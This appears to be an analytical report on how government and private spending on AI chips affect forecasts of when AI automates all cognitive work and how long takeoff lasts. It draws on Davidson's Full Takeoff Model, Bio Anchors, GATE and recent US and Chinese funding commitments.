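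The date of a government's very large training run is less certain than the amount of compute it could use. Developers normally test their methods on a series of smaller runs first, and money can't shorten that sequence much. A war over Taiwan might also prompt a national project, but it would cut off most of the chips the project needed.

### More money, or the same chips in one place

If chip factories are already at full capacity, government spending raises chip prices without adding to the world's compute. For example, the government might add $126 billion, the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, to $755 billion of private capex. Total spending and chip prices would both rise 17%, and the government would get one in seven of the chips that would otherwise have gone to private buyers.

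Even if suppliers could meet all the extra demand, the year's purchases would rise only 17%, or 0.07 orders of magnitude. Pooling existing chips would raise the largest project's compute by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. While supply is tight, a state's power to combine chips therefore matters far more than its budget. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* implies a similar gain from pooling. It assumes that a company could gather only 10–40% of existing supply for a distributed run, so a state that commandeered everything would have 2.5 to 10 times as much.

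Pooling has limits of its own, though:

- It works only once. After the state has combined all the chips, the largest run can grow only as fast as the total stock.
- Running every American chip for 100 days would use 27% of a year's American compute. If Americans own more than about 37% of the world's AI chips, as they almost certainly do, this exceeds Davidson's limit of a tenth of the world's annual compute for one run.
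- Chips in the national run can't serve customers. At their present revenue, 100 days without sales would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about $32 billion, and cloud companies would lose revenue too.
- A bigger training run may bring forward the date at which AI can do all cognitive work, but it adds no chips for running that AI afterwards.

More money would not immediately give US intelligence agencies more computing power. The White House approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for agencies such as the CIA and the NSA, according to Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, which cites the *New York Times*. Even if Congress approved the money at once, the agencies would wait a long time for Amazon and other suppliers to build secure data centres with enough power and liquid cooling. Officials are moving another $800 million to get computing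 power sooner, United Daily News reports. The chips this buys would presumably have gone to other customers.

Over several years, public money could do more by expanding supply. Aschenbrenner estimates that a very large chip factory costs about $20 billion, so $126 billion a year would pay for six a year, although they would take years to open. The government can also take on risk that private suppliers may refuse. A memory maker that fears an AI bust will build cautiously even if prices are high today, and a guaranteed ten-year order would remove much of that fear.

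Emergency powers would free less capacity than they did in the Second World War, because AI already uses nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A government could also force chipmakers to accept lower prices, which would save money but wouldn't produce more chips while factories were full.

### How a government could lower the total

Public spending adds to the total only if companies keep spending. A company that expects the state to take over its data centres in 2028 has little reason to finish them in 2027. With private capital spending at 2.4% of GDP and a government programme at 0.4%, the total falls if companies cut back by more than a sixth. Aschenbrenner expects defence contracts rather than nationalisation, which would make such a cut less likely because the companies would still be paid.

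Merging the laboratories would also remove one of their motives for spending, since a single national project would have no domestic rival. It would still compete with China, but Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly so that it could use some of its lead to delay a training run if safety tests gave worrying results. Pooling chips could therefore raise the maximum size of a training run while delaying its start.

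Governments can also slow AI without running it. Towns across the United States have opposed data centres over electricity demand and higher bills, and Amodei has called for companies to pace the development of new models. A tax on AI profits would hit investment quickly, because the largest companies already spend slightly more on capex than their businesses generate in cash. They would have to either borrow to pay the tax or buy fewer chips.

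Trump has no plans at present to restrict spending on AI, and he supports a rapid expansion of data centres. In a takeoff that lasts several years, however, a different administration might restrict spending in response to much higher unemployment or a serious accident. A model in which governments can only add to spending leaves out this possibility.

### What governments have committed

The US government's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. Its budget is far smaller than the Manhattan Project's, though some officials compare the two.

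| Commitment | Amount | Source of money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Public | Pledged |
| Genesis Mission, companies | $2.5 billion | Private | Pledged, in forms such as compute and access to models |
| AI supercomputers at the Department of Energy | $1.2 billion | Public | Both chambers of Congress rejected the request |
| Chips for intelligence agencies | $9 billion | Public | Needs approval from Congress |

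The $5 billion from more than 15 agencies covers research funding, datasets and facilities as well as computing resources, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The awards announced so far are much smaller. In October, for example, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported $159 million for new projects.

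Congress has been cautious about paying for more. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that in November a Senate committee proposed at most $468 million for Genesis work at the Department of Energy. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding was limiting what the mission could achieve.

Some of the new money may also replace existing funding. Federal research funding as a whole is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The White House has asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*), a cut nearly as large as the entire Genesis pledge. The same budget request would give the Department of Energy's Office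 of Science 13% less than in 2026 (FedScoop, *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*).

Even if Congress approved the whole $9 billion for intelligence chips, that and the $5 billion for Genesis would total only $14 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The five companies spend that much on capex in a week. The much larger sums that politicians announce are usually private money. Trump presented the $500 billion Stargate data-centre programme at the White House in January 2025, for example, but the money was to come from OpenAI, SoftBank and other investors.

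China's public commitments are harder to compare because the money comes through state investment funds, state banks and local governments. Its third national chip fund, founded in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, and a national AI fund founded in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Both invest over several years, and the chip fund supports all kinds of chipmaking. Spread evenly over five years, the chip fund's capital would come to $9.5 billion a year, about what the five American companies spend in five days. The two funds are only part of China's support and a poor guide to its total in 2026, but they do not amount to war-scale mobilisation.

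## How spending assumptions move the dates

A spending assumption can change when a forecast has takeoff begin and when it has takeoff end. It may move one date more than the other, which changes the length of takeoff even if the end date hardly moves. It is simplest to start with takeoff itself, holding everything except spending constant.

### One gap, three spending paths

Suppose that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, which is Davidson's best guess. Let FLOP per dollar improve by 25% a year and software by 31%, about the rates he expects just after a wake-up. Since ln(10,000) = 9.21,

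years of takeoff = 9.21 / (0.25 + 0.31 + growth of spending).

| Growth of spending | Source of the rate | Total growth | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Bio Anchors, once spending reaches its ceiling | 59% | 15.6 years |
| 28% | Bio Anchors, before the ceiling | 84% | 11.0 years |
| 97% | Full Takeoff Model, after the wake-up | 153% | 6.0 years |

Extra growth has diminishing effects. The first 25 percentage points save 4.6 years, and the next 69 save only 5.0.

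The 97% path is also hard to sustain for six years, because 75 of those points come from giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. If the share can rise tenfold, it reaches its limit after ln(10) / 0.75 = 3.1 years. By then the run has covered 3.07 × 1.53 = 4.7 of the 9.21. Spending can now grow only at 22%, as fast as the supply of chips, so the remaining 4.5 takes 4.5 / 0.78 = 5.8 years. Takeoff lasts 8.9 years instead of 6.0. (Davidson gets about eight because he rounds the speeds up.)

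If the share can rise a hundredfold, takeoff ends before the share reaches its limit and still lasts 6.0 years. If the share is already at its limit when takeoff starts, takeoff lasts 9.21 / 0.78 = 11.8 years. That is longer than on the 28% path, even though investors have woken up.

At the end of 2026, the largest training run would have room to grow roughly 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, before reaching Davidson's limit of a tenth of the computation the world's chips could do in a year. Epoch AI's figures for a national project suggest that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, the roughly 53 million that the world may have at the end of 2026 could do about 2 × 10^30 in a year, which puts the limit for one run at about 2 × 10^29. The largest run in early 2025 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and, growing fourfold a year, would reach about 5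 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. In 2022, Davidson saw room for three to four orders of magnitude. A takeoff that began now with the inputs above would last about seven years.

### Sooner to arrive, longer to finish

Spending before takeoff tends to bring full automation forward, but it can also make takeoff longer. Suppose today's AI is two orders of magnitude short of doing 20% of cognitive tasks, and the largest training run could raise its share of chips tenfold. In one case, spending grows by 3% a year until takeoff starts and then surges. In the other, the surge starts today.

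| Surge begins | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of takeoff | 7.8 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Today | 3.0 | 11.8 | 14.8 |

The early surge brings full automation forward by 1.9 years but lengthens takeoff by 2.9 years, because spending has almost no room left to grow by the time takeoff begins.

The whole 1.9 years comes from expanding chip production earlier. In both cases the largest training run has raised its share of chips tenfold by the time AI can do everything, and a tenfold increase adds the same amount whether it comes early or late. So outbidding others for existing chips moves the start of takeoff much more than the end, while building chip factories early also moves the end.

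This arithmetic leaves out AI's help with research. In the second case, AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives almost five years sooner, so it can start improving chips and algorithms earlier. That would bring full automation forward by more than 1.9 years, and takeoff would lengthen by less than 2.9 years.

Which date matters depends on how someone wants to use the time. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that safety research may be especially useful on AI that resembles later, dangerous systems but is not yet dangerous. A longer takeoff gives researchers more time with such systems, but in this example they gain those 2.9 years and lose 4.8 years of preparation before takeoff.

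The Full Takeoff Model contains a similar trade-off that does not depend on investors. A wider gap between the compute needed for partial automation and for full automation makes takeoff slower. But if the compute needed for full automation stays the same, the wider gap also brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI becomes useful earlier. A slow takeoff could still come with late full automation if AI automated the easy tasks, then stalled on the next ones and lost its funding.

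### What the Full Takeoff Model gives

People quote several dates from this model, depending on which run they have seen.

| Run | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation with best-guess inputs | 2044 | About 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations, in the published summary | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| Median on the website's description page | 2045 | 3.6 years |
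| Median with much lower training requirements | 2033 | 1.7 years |

The website's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years, but its results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, matches the published summary. The description probably dates from an earlier run. The two-year difference hardly matters here, because a tenth of the simulations reach full automation before 2030 and another tenth don't reach it before 2100.

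The results page gives median dates of 2036.6 for the wake-up, 2038.3 for the start of takeoff, and 2043.3 for full automation. The last two dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff length is 2.9 years, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. A minority of very long takeoffs raises the average length to 5.1 years. One simulated takeoff in ten takes more than 12 years, which a planner who looks only at the median would miss.

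Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors provides the best evidence on spending. Faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run brings full automation forward by about two years, and help from AI systems that fall short of full automation brings it forward by about six more. Part of that six-year effect comes from extra spending, because compute budgets grow with world output. Other features of the model delay full automation, so with best-guess requirements the date moves from 2050 to 2044, a net change of six years.

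Davidson also tested which inputs most affect the length of takeoff by moving each from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The compute required for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap. The rest of the top seven concern research and automation, such as how much progress slows when many researchers work in parallel. Neither the wake-up threshold nor any growth rate of spending was in the top seven.

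The worked example suggests why. If the run's share can rise tenfold, takeoff lasts 10.5 years when chip production grows 10% a year and 7.2 years when it grows 40%, the two ends of Davidson's range. Widening the gap from one order of magnitude to eight, the range he considers plausible, lengthens takeoff from 1.5 years to 20.7.

Still, the ranking probably understates how much spending matters. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the test "a superficial sensitivity analysis". The test varies the spending inputs one at a time, so it doesn't show what happens if investors hold back on all of them at once, though Davidson expects these inputs to rise and fall together and builds that correlation into his 10,000 simulations. The ranking also covers effects on the length of takeoff, and spending before takeoff could move the arrival date a lot without changing that length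 much.

### The same model with newer data

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reran the model with data up to late 2024. It separates two changes that people often confuse when they say forecasts have shortened.

| Change | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Inputs grow faster | Late 2034 |
| Full automation needs less compute | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

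The starting date is 2040 rather than 2044, probably because this version lets developers make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on each task. Davidson found that this tradeoff brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

Faster growth in inputs brings the date of transformative AI forward by five or six years if the original requirement of 10^36 FLOP is right, and by three or four if the requirement is only 2 × 10^32. A difference in growth rates has less time to compound when the goal is closer, so the spending assumption matters less to the forecasts of people who think transformative AI is near.

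Spending explains only part of the faster growth in effective compute. In the article, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original. In continuous rates, that is a rise from 92% to 248%, or 156 percentage points. About 82 of those points come from software, which triples every year instead of doubling every two and a half years. Spending and better chips together account for the other 74.

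To keep up this pace of spending, leading companies would each have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for training data centres by around 2030, and about as much again to serve customers. The author considers this unlikely unless AI seems very close to full automation, so the article's scenarios slow the growth of compute from 2025 and slow algorithmic progress at half that rate. They give an average date of 2030, with an aggressive case of 2026, which has almost certainly failed already, and a conservative case of 2035.

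Those scenarios use spreadsheets instead of the full simulation, so they leave out most of the feedback from AI to investment. They also give little indication of whether developers can afford the path. A reader commented that data centres would probably cost more than the article assumed. The author agreed, and noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train when the company was spending $7 billion a year on compute. If a training run takes only about 5% of a developer's compute budget, the developer could afford the run but not its total compute spending.

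### Lower investment in GATE

The research wedge and the uncertainty setting in *GATE* together cut first-year AI investment from 24% of gross world product to about 15%. The model's adjustment costs make the resulting drop in compute much smaller.

With the default starting stock of chips, the formula for adjustment costs gives these amounts for the first year:

| Spending on compute | Compute added, as a multiple of the starting stock |
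|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| $10 trillion | 4.2 |
| $20 trillion | 5.1 |

Halving the budget from $20 trillion to $10 trillion reduces the new compute by 17%. Cutting the budget a hundredfold, to roughly what the world was spending at the start of 2025, reduces it by three-quarters, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. World compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would take about fifteen months to make up the difference.

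This loss covers only one year, and further years of low spending would add to it. But it suggests that GATE's enormous budgets are not the main reason for its early dates. An error in the chip-supply formula also hides how much the spending assumption matters. Real chip supply has expanded far more cheaply than the formula allows, so a budget cut would remove more compute in the real world than it does in GATE.

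### When harder tasks cause an earlier wake-up

The Full Takeoff Model uses one curve to set the compute needed for both easy and hard tasks. As a result, if a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks alone, investors wake up sooner, which partly cancels the effect of the change. With a thousandfold increase, the simulation gives a takeoff of 8.6 years. Rewriting the curve so that the requirements for easy tasks no longer depend on those for hard ones raises this to 11 years.

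The opposite case gives a rough idea of how much the timing of the wake-up affects the date of full automation. Suppose that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs only a small algorithmic trick to do all of them, so the gap almost disappears. With the original curve, the wake-up comes three years later and full automation comes little more than a year sooner. With the rewritten curve, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner. The three-year delay in the wake-up therefore delays full automation by about two years, though some of that is because the original curve also delays the point at which AI can help with easy research tasks.

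Davidson expects the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but his best-guess curve doesn't reflect this. Changing the curve to match brings full automation forward by a little over two years. Few users would notice this choice, but it moves the date about as much as the difference in spending between this model and Bio Anchors.

### If software improves without more chips

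In all of these calculations, spending matters less if AI can improve its own algorithms on existing chips. The debate is mainly about the value of r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles.

Suppose that AI does all software research and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes

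2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 1, the pace is steady. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, which researchers call a software-only singularity.

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts r at around 2 after allowing for the need to run experiments, so each doubling of software takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve between a hundredfold and a thousandfold in just over three months. Buying a hundredfold increase in physical compute would take nearly ten years if chip production grew at 22% a year and FLOP per dollar at 25%.

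Davidson gives such an acceleration a 65% chance and expects it to last for two or three orders of magnitude. He started at 50%, based on data about how much less compute each generation of image-recognition software needed for the same result. He went up to 85% because better software also makes AI more capable, and a more capable researcher may be worth many copies of a weaker one. He then came down to 70% because researchers need chips for experiments, and to 65% because some past algorithms may have beaten older ones only on bigger computers.

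METR's simplified model doesn't separate coding from research taste, the skill of judging which ideas are worth trying. METR allows that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if AI with superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude more efficient. Better taste would partly substitute for chips, since a lab that picks better experiments can run fewer of them.

One argument for the importance of chips is that computing power grew exponentially throughout the years Davidson's data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. If half of it did, his first estimate of r for image recognition would drop from 2.9 to 1.45.

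Experiments might not become a bottleneck straight away. If each doubling of efficiency needs twice as many experiments, but each experiment takes half as much compute, a fixed stock of chips is enough. That stock falls short when the number of experiments more than doubles each time, or when researchers have to test larger and more capable systems. Davidson wouldn't be surprised if this stopped the acceleration after a couple of orders of magnitude.

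A comparison of chess programs does little to settle whether newer algorithms need modern hardware. Stockfish from 2021 beats Fritz from 1998 by about 1,000 rating points when both run on little compute, and by about 800 when both get a hundred times more. That suggests the newer algorithm didn't need modern hardware. But Stockfish can match Fritz with 100 times less compute at the lower level and about 500 times less at the higher level, which suggests that it did.

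The long delays that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects when spending slows apply only if no software-only singularity happens.

Even if Davidson is right, his loop starts only once AI can do all software research. In the median simulation that happens about five months before AI can do all cognitive work, so most of takeoff is already over. Partial automation speeds things up earlier, but mainly in the last two years:

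| Years before full automation | Time for FLOP per dollar to double | Time for software to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |

If spending grows at 22% a year throughout, it accounts for 29% of the growth in effective compute five years before the end and less than 4% one year before. The second figure is too low if AI is also enlarging the economy. World output in the model doubles in 0.7 years at that point, which would raise spending growth to about 118% a year, but spending would still account for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute.

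In this model, spending largely determines when AI becomes good enough to take over research, and has much less influence on what happens afterwards. *The case for AGI by 2030* expects growth in investment and the research workforce to hit bottlenecks around 2030, so that AI either matches people by about then or its progress slows significantly. An early software loop would weaken that argument. If AI could do most software research by 2030 without quite matching people at everything else, progress might continue at full speed after investment stopped growing. If it could do only a fifth of that research, the bottlenecks would matter nearly as much as the article claims.
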